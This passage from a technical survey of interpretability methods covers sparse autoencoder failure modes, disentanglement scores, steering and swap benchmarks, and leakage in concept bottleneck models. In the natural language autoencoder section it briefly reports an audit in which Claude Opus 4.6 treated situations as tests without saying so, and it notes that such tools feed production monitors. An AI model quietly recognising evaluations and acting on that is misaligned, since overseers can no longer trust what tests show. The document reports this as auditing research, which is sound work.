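An SAE with too few features tends to mix correlated factors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that an SAE with enough features does the same if too few of them can be active at once. They built activations from five factors with orthogonal directions in 20 dimensions. Each factor was on 40 percent of the time, so an average of two were on per input. The first factor was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

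An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five factors correctly. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The features for factors two through five each took on part of the first factor but no part of one another, so the uncorrelated pairs stayed separate even at the lower L0. When the researchers made the correlations negative, those four features took on a negative amount of the first factor.

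A calculation with two factors explains the pattern. Let *c* and *u* each be on (1) or off (0), with directions at right angles, and suppose the SAE has a feature for *c* but none to spare for *u*. It can still reconstruct some of *u*, through the decoder bias, which it adds to every input, and through the feature for *c*, if that feature's direction includes some *u*. The squared error is smallest when the total amount of *u* matches its average both when *c* is on and when *c* is off. The feature for *c* therefore includes an amount of *u* equal to

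*p*(*u* on | *c* on) − *p*(*u* on | *c* off).

If each factor is on half the time and they agree in 80 percent of inputs, this amount is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The feature's direction becomes (1, 0.6), the same tilt that this correlation gave the difference of means in the worked example with labels. The average squared error for *u* drops from 0.25 to 0.16, so the training objective rewards the tilt. The amount is zero for independent factors and negative for negatively correlated ones. Negative correlations are common in language, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a feature for French poetry that includes a meaningless negative amount of Harry Potter.

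In a larger experiment with 50 factors, of which 11 were on in an average input, an SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed factors together in every feature. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing but left many features correct. At an L0 of 5, the mixed SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE built from the true factors. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which here would have led them to reject the correct dictionary. An SAE that began training with too many active features recovered once its L0 came down to 11, but one that began with too few never fully did.

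As a diagnostic, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosine between every pair of feature directions. Mixing makes directions more alike, and in the artificial data the average was lowest at the true L0. They also trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, the average rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier recognises a labelled concept from only a few features, worked best at around the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, even for large models.

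The evidence from language models is indirect, because nobody has a list of their true factors to compare with the features. One of the Gemma curves was nearly flat over a wide range, so the diagnostic is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. There may be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some features in Gemma appeared cleaner while others appeared more mixed. A more direct way to check one feature is the same as for a direction fitted to labels, which is to test it on examples where the concept appears without the others that usually accompany it.

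### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

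Some unmatched features are still interpretable. Shared features were easier to describe on average, but one unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. A single SAE therefore misses factors that another run would have found, so a model may represent a concept even if the SAE has no feature for it.

The overlap between runs depends on the SAE's design and training. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the code were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that runs shared more than 90 percent of their features. These results are compatible with Peng and colleagues' finding that most features in small SAEs reappear in larger ones. A core of features seems to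 be stable across runs, and much of what a larger dictionary adds depends on the run. Leask and colleagues also found inconsistent decompositions of the same activations.

Martin-Linares and Ling tried to isolate a core set of features. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B seven times, with about 65,000 features each time. After each round, they kept the smallest set of features that accounted for 90 percent of the measured contribution to the model's predictions and carried their encoder weights over to the next round. In the end, 197 features survived both of the last two selections. Because the carried-over weights were frozen, their survival is stronger evidence that the features remained useful than that independent runs would have found them.

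Training several SAEs with different seeds and keeping the features that recur is a sensible precaution, but it can't catch every error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary, even if it starts there. Correlations in the data cause this, and they are the same for every seed, so a mixed feature may recur as reliably as a clean one.

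### What the features leave out

An SAE rebuilds activations only approximately, and the error *h* − *ĥ* may contain part of the concept someone is looking for. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model gets when the reconstruction replaces the original activations at one layer. With the best SAEs of that time, the model usually predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers had tended to report the damage as a small rise in prediction error, which can make it look smaller than it is. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because each improvement takes more computing power as models get better. Bushnaq's estimate was an informal extrapolation, and newer SAEs may do better.

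*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that the error may be pathological and non-linear, according to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's summary, so users may not be able to ignore it as they could random noise. A non-linear part would be a problem for the whole approach, since an SAE can only add up linear directions. Paulo and Belrose suggest that non-linear structure might also help to explain the differences between seeds, if each run approximates a curve with a different set of straight lines.

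A few labels for a concept are enough to check whether an SAE's features contain all the information about it. The check trains one probe on the SAE's reconstruction and another on the reconstruction error. If the second probe can predict the concept, the features miss some of that information, and an explanation built from them is incomplete.

### Training on differences between inputs

Joshi and colleagues also use a sparse code, but apply it to the difference between two activation vectors. For example, the descriptions "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" each involve five concepts but differ in only three: the adjective, the colour and the texture. As with counterfactual pairs, subtracting one vector from the other cancels what the two texts share if the model encodes concepts linearly. A sparse shift autoencoder then reconstructs the difference from as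 few directions as possible, without labels for which concepts changed or how many.

Sparsity identifies the right directions because any mixture of them requires more active features overall. Suppose some pairs differ only in *c*, an equal number differ only in *u*, and an equal number differ in both, by unrelated amounts. With one direction for *c* and another for *u*, the three kinds of pair need one, one and two active features. With directions for *c* and *c* + *u*, they need one, two and two, because representing a change in *u* alone requires subtracting *c* from *c* + *u*.

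Joshi and colleagues prove that the method recovers the direction of every concept that varies within pairs, up to order and scale, on the following conditions:

- The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than the layer has dimensions.
- For any two varying concepts, some pairs change the second but not the first.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously. Yes-or-no concepts break this condition if every change has the same size, though the paper cites a weaker, more technical condition that is also sufficient.

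The concepts may be correlated, which ordinary SAEs handle badly. The table gives some of the results on Gemma-2-2B. The score measures how well the learned features correlate with the true concept labels, and 1 is perfect.

| Data | SAE trained on differences | Public SAE trained on activations | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Word pairs, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
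| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The new method has a large advantage only on the correlated word pairs, a small semi-artificial dataset that suits its assumptions. On the four realistic datasets, its lead over the public SAE is modest, and the probes do better than both. The score for biographies varied by about 0.2 between runs, which is more than the lead.

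Joshi and colleagues suggest that any two texts from a dataset could serve as a pair, but their main tests used datasets built around contrasts. Two unrelated paragraphs might differ in hundreds of ways, and the concepts that vary across a large collection of such pairs could easily outnumber the layer's dimensions, in which case the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Starting from the model's behaviour

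An SAE is meant to list every factor in a layer, whether or not the model's answer depends on it. Goyal and colleagues instead start from the answer. Their example is a language model that reads short biographies and answers whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and doctors and no for painters and teachers. For occupations in between, such as accountant, it answers yes more often for men than for women. The model's probability of answering yes therefore falls into four groups, which the concepts of occupation and gender explain.

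Goyal and colleagues call a concept causally differentiating for two groups if a change in that concept, and in no other single concept, can move an input from the first group to the second. Occupation separates the high earners from the low earners, and gender separates the male accountants from the female ones. The method finds such concepts without labels for either:

1. Sort the model's responses into groups, by hand or by clustering the probabilities.
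2. Train a small layer with a few units on top of the model's final layer, so that a linear function of its units followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, predicts the group. This discards factors that don't help to predict the behaviour.
3. For each pair of groups, guess a shift δ that changes only one unit. Then train the layer so that at least one input *x* from the first group and one input *x*′ from the second differ by just that shift, by minimising ‖τ(*x*′) − τ(*x*) − δ‖², where τ(*x*) is the layer's output for *x*.
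4. Require the shifts, taken together, to involve every unit.

Predicting the groups determines the concepts only up to a linear mixture and a shift. The third step can remove the mixture because changing gender alone would move two units after a rotation. If every concept distinguishes some pair of groups in this way, the method provably recovers all the concepts up to order and scale.

On artificial data with two or three factors, the recovered units correlated with the true factors at 0.89 to 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for versions without the third step. The gain was smallest with three factors and the most complicated mixing, where the correlation was 0.89, against 0.86 for the better of the two simpler versions. In that case, a stricter score for separation showed a clearer difference, 0.89 against 0.54.

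These tests involve only two or three factors, so they provide little evidence about behaviour that depends on dozens. The central assumption also fails whenever a behaviour changes only if two concepts change together. For example, a model might refuse only requests that are both dangerous and detailed. Goyal and colleagues also apply the method to refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, but acknowledge that they can't verify the assumption there because the true concepts are unknown. The method is useful for learning why a model treats two kinds of input differently, but it can't find a concept that has no effect on the chosen behaviour.

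### Current practice

Some researchers now question whether models need untangling. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that neurons in the early image model InceptionV1 looked mixed more because of architectural problems and weak tools than because of superposition. Cammarata reports that in a model with later architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. A neuron that is easy to describe can still respond a little to a second factor, so the claim is more relevant to understanding neurons than to isolating one concept.

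The two best-known industrial interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main goal had been to break models down into interpretable components and explain how these produce behaviour. That team now prioritises work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving tractable, although it has been difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms.

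*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces one tool for such translation, the natural language autoencoder. It is structured like an SAE, but with text in place of the sparse code. One language model turns an activation vector into a description, and a second turns the description back into a vector. Both start as copies of the model under study, and reinforcement learning trains them together to make the rebuilt vector match the original. This removes the separate step of naming features, and a sentence can express relations that a list of active features can't.

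The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models. They could also identify user traits that the context implied, such as gender or occupation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so, which the researchers corroborated with other methods. The Jacobian lens, another current tool, reads out concepts at intermediate layers by averaging measurements of how small changes in activations affect later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by fitting clusters of activations separately and discarding those that gave poor readings.

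Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. Their descriptions may also mention a concept, such as gender, without showing which direction encodes it or what else that direction encodes. A user can still use the descriptions to choose which concepts to look for, then collect examples with and without each concept and fit a direction to them.

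## Testing whether an extracted concept is separate from the rest

Labelled examples are enough to check whether a feature tracks only its own concept. Checking that a change to the feature does not affect other concepts requires intervening on the model, and this test is harder to pass.

### Scores based on correlation

The usual starting point is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each of *K* concepts, one finds the feature whose values correlate most strongly with the concept's labels, then averages the correlations:

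MCC = (1/*K*) Σⱼ |corr(*f*ⱼ, *z*ⱼ)|,

where *z*ⱼ is the label for concept *j* and *f*ⱼ is its best feature. A score of 1 means that every concept has a feature that matches it up to scale. A lower score is hard to interpret, because the concept might be missing from the features, mixed with another concept, or split over several features.

In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) use four scores that distinguish these cases. They train a classifier to predict each concept *j* from all *m* features and record each feature *i*'s share in the prediction, *R*ᵢⱼ, where the shares for each concept add up to 1. Rescaling these shares to add up to 1 for each feature gives *P*ᵢⱼ = *R*ᵢⱼ/Σₖ *R*ᵢₖ.

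- Disentanglement is high if each feature matters to only one concept: *D*ᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ log_K *P*ᵢⱼ. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to features with larger shares.
- Completeness is high if each concept depends on only one feature: *C*ⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ *R*ᵢⱼ log_m *R*ᵢⱼ.
- Informativeness is 1 minus the classifier's error, so it is high if the features contain the concept at all.
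- Explicitness is high if a simple classifier can read the concept. One trains classifiers of increasing capacity and plots their error. If *A* is the area between this curve and its lowest point, then *E* = 1 − *A*/*A*₀, where *A*₀ is the area for an error that falls in a straight line from guessing to the best possible value.

Suppose there are three features and two concepts. Features 1 and 2 each carry half of concept A, and feature 3 carries all of concept B.

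| | Share in predicting A | Share in predicting B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 1 |

Every feature matters to one concept only, so disentanglement is 1. Completeness is 1 for B, but for A it is

1 + 2 × ½ log₃ ½ = 1 − log₃ 2 ≈ 0.37.

High disentanglement with low completeness indicates splitting, while mixing gives the opposite pattern. If feature 1 took a different value for each of the four combinations of A and B, and the other two features carried no information about either, completeness would be 1 for both concepts and disentanglement would be 0. Informativeness would also be 1, because a flexible classifier could still recover both concepts from feature 1.

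Completeness depends on the size of the dictionary because of the logarithm's base, so it is comparable only between dictionaries of the same size. With 16,384 features instead of three, the same even split of A over two features would score 0.93, and an even split over ten would score 0.76. Explicitness also depends on size. On images with seven factors, Eastwood and colleagues found that it rose from 0.72 for a representation with 10 units to 0.93 for one with 500, though both contained nearly all the information.

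The four scores also connect to identifiability. Suppose there are as many features as concepts, the measure of importance is suitable, and the simplest classifier is linear. Four perfect scores then mean that the features match the concepts up to order and sign. If only informativeness and explicitness are perfect, the features may be any invertible linear mixture of the concepts. The earlier pair of units that hold the sum and difference of size and position is such a mixture, and it scores 0 for disentanglement and completeness.

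The table of shares has columns only for labelled concepts, which is a serious limitation. If a unit holds size plus position but only size and shape are labelled, its disentanglement is 1. Its correlation with size would be about 0.71 if size and position were independent and equally variable, but random noise in place of position could lower the correlation just as much. These scores can therefore support a claim that a concept is separate from other labelled concepts, but not that it is separate from unlabelled factors.

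### When the scores mislead

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 papers on recovering hidden factors. Of these, 25 relied on the MCC and only two on the disentanglement framework. To test the scores themselves, the researchers built representations by formula from known factors, so poor training could not cause a wrong score.

Correlated concepts inflate the MCC. Suppose one unit holds 2*c* + *u* and another holds *c* + 2*u*, where *c* and *u* have equal variance. If *c* and *u* are independent, each unit correlates with its main concept at 0.89. If the concepts themselves correlate at 0.9, that correlation rises to 0.99, although the units mix the concepts as before. In the researchers' experiments, the MCC of a mixed representation reached 0.97. The disentanglement score, by contrast, fell close to zero for moderate mixing, which made a mixed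 representation hard to tell from a useless one. The simplest precaution is to compute the scores on test examples in which the concepts vary independently.

Having many more features than concepts, as SAEs do, makes some scores too high and others too low. When a representation mixed all the factors linearly, its disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of features per factor increased from 1.5 to 10. When each factor had its own group of units, the MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as the groups grew from two units to ten, because no single unit held the whole factor.

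Some features will also match a concept by chance. For *m* random features and *n* examples, the best correlation is roughly √(2 ln *m*/*n*). Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting the MCC when *m* is more than a tenth of *n*, but by their formula the number of examples matters much more than this ratio. With 4,096 features, the best correlation expected by chance is about 0.18 for 500 examples and 0.58 for 50. They also recommend scoring a set of random features of the same size, which is safer than relying on the ratio. Choosing each feature on one set of examples and scoring it on another removes most of the inflation.

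None of the scores examined could detect when a factor is jointly determined by several others. In an electrical circuit, current and resistance determine the voltage, so a representation that omits voltage loses no information, but the scores still penalise the omission. The tests used continuous factors, and the exact figures may differ for yes-or-no concepts.

### Steering one feature and measuring every concept

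Mueller and colleagues designed the steering experiments mentioned earlier to find out whether good correlational scores predict selective control. An artificial grammar generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with labels for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

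One example is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", which is in the active voice and present tense, has a positive tone and is about science. To imitate the correlations in ordinary text, the researchers oversampled positive sentences about science until positive tone and the science topic reached a chosen correlation, from 0 to 1. The test sentences had no such correlation.

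They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations, including ReLU and TopK SAEs, SpADE, which allows for concepts with less regular geometry, and sparse shift autoencoders. For comparison, they used public SAEs trained on ordinary text, as well as probes trained with labels. The concepts were linearly separable in both models, since each probe detected its own concept almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the others.

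Probes had the highest MCC up to a training correlation of 0.9, but their scores dropped sharply beyond that. TopK SAEs and sparse shift autoencoders were generally the best of the methods that don't use labels. Every kind of SAE scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness. As in the worked example, most features belonged to one concept, but most concepts were split over several features. A classifier restricted to a limited number of features generally improved little beyond about ten, though with ReLU SAEs it was still improving at that point.

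From these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective. If it failed, they expected it to fail by moving the target too little, since each feature held only part of its concept. They tested this as follows:

1. For each concept value, such as "science", choose the SAE feature that correlates with it most.
2. Set that feature to five times its maximum in the training data and convert the features back into activations. Add the SAE's original reconstruction error, so that imperfect reconstruction does not count as an effect of steering.
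3. Run the rest of the model, and use probes on the final layer to measure how far the log-odds of every concept value have moved.

Let Δᵢⱼ be the change in concept value *j* after steering the feature for value *i*. Then

selectivity of feature *i* = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|,

independence of concept *i* = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼᵢ|.

Both sums leave out all values of the concept that *i* belongs to, because making a sentence more positive should also make it less negative. Selectivity is low if a feature moves many concepts, and independence is low if many features move a concept. Neither score has an upper limit, and a score of 1 means the intended effect equals all the side effects combined.

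The table gives the averages at a low and a high training correlation.

| SAE | Training correlation | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: independence | Gemma: selectivity | Gemma: independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
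| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Steering raised the target concept, but the side effects were large. The denominator of each selectivity score sums the side effects on seven to nine values of other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.25 means the average side effect was roughly half the size of the intended effect. At 0.84, it was about a seventh. Some individual features were much more selective than average, and the best scored 1.29. Because the denominator is a sum, testing more concepts lowers the score, so selectivities from studies with different lists of concepts are not comparable.

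The study rules out two explanations for the side effects. Correlation in the training data is not the main cause, because raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered some scores and raised others. The choice of features does not explain the side effects either. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) had found that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output, but when Mueller and colleagues instead chose features by their estimated influence on the final-layer probes, the effects grew larger and selectivity fell slightly.

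The researchers acknowledge that generated sentences are much narrower than ordinary text, and that they studied only four concepts, all of them categories rather than quantities. They trained the sparse shift autoencoders on the final layer and the other SAEs on a middle layer, so the choice of layer may explain part of the difference between designs. They measured all the selectivity scores at one high steering strength. They tested steering only with SAE features, so the results don't show whether the probes' directions would have been more selective.

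A study of image captions found few side effects from steering, but this is only weak evidence against these results. In *SAE++* (2026), steering changed the presence of 20 unrelated concepts in at most about 0.5 percent of judgements. Those concepts were rare in the captions to begin with, so steering had few chances to remove them. Such a test is much easier to pass than one against the few concepts that usually accompany the target. *SAE++* also notes that its check covers a limited set of side effects.

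Many evaluations of steering don't test whether the target concept is separate from others. Shi and colleagues point out that a common procedure scores fluency, instruction following and the presence of the target concept at different steering strengths, but not changes in other concepts. They describe a better design, from work on clinical data, that trains probes for target and off-target concepts on unmodified data and keeps them fixed while the steering strength varies. This distinguishes between concepts that can be steered selectively, concepts that the model encodes but entangles with others, and concepts that the test cannot find.

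### Why additive effects need not be selective

As noted earlier, when Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the effects simply added up. They call two features disjoint if the joint effect on a concept equals the sum of the separate effects:

Δ(both) = Δ(first) + Δ(second).

The sum of the individual effects predicted the joint effect with an *R*² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE design tested, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. This held in both models and at both low and high training correlations.

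Features whose steering effects add may still not be separate, because each can affect several concepts. Suppose steering feature A raises the log-odds of concept A by 2 and of concept B by 1, while steering feature B raises B by 2 and A by 1. Steering both raises the log-odds of each concept by 3, as the sum predicts, yet each feature affects both concepts. In a network that responded linearly to steering, any two features would pass this additivity test, even if they were copies of the same direction. Mueller and colleagues describe their features as working in disjoint subspaces, but additivity is not enough to support that claim.

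If effects are additive and also grow in proportion to steering strength, a user who has measured the side effects can cancel them. In the example, steering feature A at two-thirds strength and feature B at minus one-third raises concept A by 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 and leaves concept B unchanged, since 2/3 − 2/3 = 0. Combining the features gives selective control that neither gives alone. This works only for concepts on the user's list, and the study did not try it.

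### Swapping in values from another input

Setting a feature to five times its maximum puts the model in a state that no real input would produce. Huang and colleagues avoid this in RAVEL with interchange interventions, swaps like the earlier one between Paris and Tokyo.

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least four attributes for each. It uses two measures:

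- Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the other entity's value, such as "Asia" for Paris.
- Isolation is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays correct, such as "French".

The overall score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. An intervention with no effect would score about 50 percent, because it would isolate perfectly but cause nothing, so readers need to look at both scores as well as the average.

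The strongest methods in the comparison are trained directly on swaps. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a few directions in the activations until swapping the values along them produces the right new answer. DAS is trained only to cause this change, so Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version that is also trained to keep the other attributes unchanged. The table shows average scores on Llama2-7B, in percent.

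| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Swapping more dimensions generally raised the cause score but lowered the isolation score. Scores also depended on the layer. For the country attribute, isolation under multi-task DAS rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

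With ordinary DAS, swapping the continent feature also changed the time zone 62 percent of the time. Multi-task training largely fixed this, but it could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude, and these pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods. When methods with different training objectives fail on the same pair, the most likely reason is that the model stores the two attributes together, at least at the last token of each entity's name, which is the only place the researchers looked.

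Later benchmarks have kept the basic design. *SAEBench* (2025) applies it to SAEs by training a mask that selects which features to swap, and *HyperDAS* (2025) uses a second network to automate part of the search for a concept's location. *MIB* (2025) includes RAVEL's questions about cities and balances them so that half the prompts ask about the attribute under test. In the best layer of Gemma-2-2B, DAS produced the expected answer for 85 percent of continent swaps, 67 percent of country swaps and 70 percent of language swaps. A learned mask over SAE features reached 72, 56 and 59 percent, and a mask over the model's ordinary units reached 71, 65 and 58 percent. For attributes known in advance, SAE features were no better overall than ordinary units.

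Even when a swap succeeds, the feature may change the output along more than one direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examined SAE features chosen for their effect on a city's country. When the features' effects had a clear structure, those effects usually spanned several directions in the output.

More flexible methods score higher, but their scores are harder to trust. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that adding a simple non-linear function to DAS raised its scores on Llama-3.1-8B from 83, 64 and 70 percent to 89, 79 and 79 percent. They warn that a flexible enough method might find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have, because the method can learn to compute it. A more flexible version with an extra network did no better on these questions, so the simpler one is the safer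 choice.

Linear methods can also give misleading results. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues (2024) that changing a subspace can alter the output through a pathway unrelated to the feature the subspace supposedly represents. A successful swap is therefore strong evidence that a feature can control an attribute, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses that feature.

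Swap tests also need an expected answer for every pair of inputs, which researchers usually compute with an algorithm written in advance. Muratore and Mathis's method needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. It measures how the unmodified model divides its probability among those answers, then trains a subspace to carry that pattern from one prompt to another. With the same amount of data and training, it performed about as well as supervised alignment on *MIB*. It can also use prompts that the model answers wrongly, which *MIB* filters out, so it can help researchers explain a model's mistakes.

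### A short protocol

1. **List the competing concepts first.** The list should include the target's usual companions and concepts with related meanings. In the test examples, all of them should vary independently of the target.
2. **Compute the correlational scores** on examples that played no part in choosing the features, and compute them for random features too. High informativeness supports the claim that the features contain the concept. High disentanglement supports the claim that each feature tracks one concept on the list. Low completeness means that the concept is split, so the next steps should test a group of features as well as the best one.
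3. **Steer at several strengths** and measure every concept on the list with fixed probes. A large effect on the target with small effects elsewhere supports a claim of selective control at those strengths. It is also worth checking general ability, since *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites a case in which steering improved safety behaviour but damaged unrelated capabilities.
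4. **Swap in values from other inputs**, using new entities and new prompts, and report cause and isolation separately. If both are high, one may claim that the feature controls the concept separately from the other attributes tested, within the range of values that real inputs produce.
5. **Steer pairs of features** if the application will combine them. Additive effects justify predicting the result of a combination, but not a claim that the features are separate.
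6. **Try a second method before blaming the model.** If one method fails, the fault may lie in the feature it found. If several supervised methods fail on the same pair of concepts, one may claim that the model probably entangles them at that location.

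## Training a model on named concepts and reducing leakage

People can train a model to have a unit for a named concept instead of searching for the concept in a finished model. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) does this with two parts. The concept predictor, *g*, turns an input *x* into a score for each named concept. The label predictor, *f*, computes the answer from those scores alone, so the model's output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Training requires examples labeled with the answer and every concept. A concept with several values, such as shape, usually becomes several yes-or-no concepts.

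A user can inspect and correct the scores. If a bird classifier gives "red wing" a score of 0.1 but the user can see a red wing, the user can change the score to 1, and *f* recomputes the answer. This works as intended only if each score encodes only its own concept, which the usual training methods do not ensure.

### Three training regimes

Koh and colleagues, who introduced CBMs in 2020, described three ways to train them:

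- In independent training, *g* learns to predict the concept labels, and *f* separately learns to predict the answer from the true labels. *f* first receives scores from *g* when the model is in use.
- In sequential training, *g* learns first, exactly as in independent training, and *f* then learns from the scores that *g* produces.
- In joint training, *g* and *f* learn together by minimising *L*(answer) + λ*L*(concepts), where λ sets the weight of the concepts.

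Only in joint training do errors in the answer change *g*.

A user can correct a score that is a probability by setting it to 0 or 1, but many CBMs pass log-odds to *f* instead, and certainty would then require an infinite value. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the usual workaround. The user sets the score to the 95th percentile of its observed values if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent.

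### How a score comes to carry other information

Suppose a CBM has one labelled concept, "large", and must predict which half of the image a sprite is in. If size and side are independent, a score that carried only size would leave *f* guessing. Joint training can avoid this by using the following scores for "large":

| | Sprite on the left | Sprite on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Large sprite | 0.99 | 0.95 |
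| Small sprite | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Every score rounds to the correct label, so the concept accuracy is 100 percent. But a flexible *f* can recover the side from how close the score is to 0 or 1. Compared with using 0.99 and 0.01 everywhere, these scores raise the average concept loss by about 0.03 bits and lower the loss for the answer by 1 bit. They therefore reduce the total loss in joint training unless λ is above about 34. A larger λ would not solve the problem, because scores of 0.99 and 0.98 would reveal the side just as well and add only 0.007 bits to the average concept loss.

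Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. If *g* mistakenly gives a large sprite on the right a size score of 0.4, a user might raise the score to 0.99. That corrects the size, but *f* now predicts that the sprite is on the left.

Two papers from 2021 drew attention to leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues trained one unit to recognise handwritten 4s and another to recognise 5s, using only images of those two digits. The two units' scores could then help to classify the other eight digits as odd or even. When Marconato, Passerini and Teso repeated the experiment in *GlanceNets*, accuracy was about 64 percent, which is leakage of about 28 percent on the scale 2 × |accuracy − ½|.

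The other paper, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by Margeloiu and colleagues, compared the training regimes. According to the summary in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), independent training came closest to the goals of a CBM, while joint and sequential training tended to encode extra information about the input. Since *g* learns in the same way in independent and sequential training, the difference between those two must come from *f*, which in sequential training can learn to use any extra information in the scores. Under all three regimes, maps of the pixels that influenced each concept suggested that the scores often were not based on meaningful parts of the image.

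In the sprite experiment, leakage appeared even though position was useless during training. The CBM had five units, three for the possible shapes and one each for size and rotation. Marconato and colleagues labelled each test image by whether the sprite was within a set distance of one corner. A linear classifier predicted this label from the five units with 90 percent accuracy, which corresponds to the 80 percent leakage they found. Because position had hardly varied in training, training did not penalise the units for responding to it, and more labels for the same kind of image would not have changed that.

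### Defining leakage and bounding it

In later work, Marconato and colleagues defined leakage as excess predictive power. Let *M* be the concept units and *U* the factors outside the named concepts. Choose an answer *Y* that depends only on *U*, and vary *U* independently of the named concepts. Leakage is then

Λ = max E[log *q*(*Y* | *M*)] − max E[log *r*(*Y*)],

where *q* is a predictor that uses the units, *r* is one that does not, and each maximum is over all possible predictors. Varying *U* independently matters because a perfectly clean size unit would predict position if large sprites were mostly on the right.

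Leakage lies between two amounts of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

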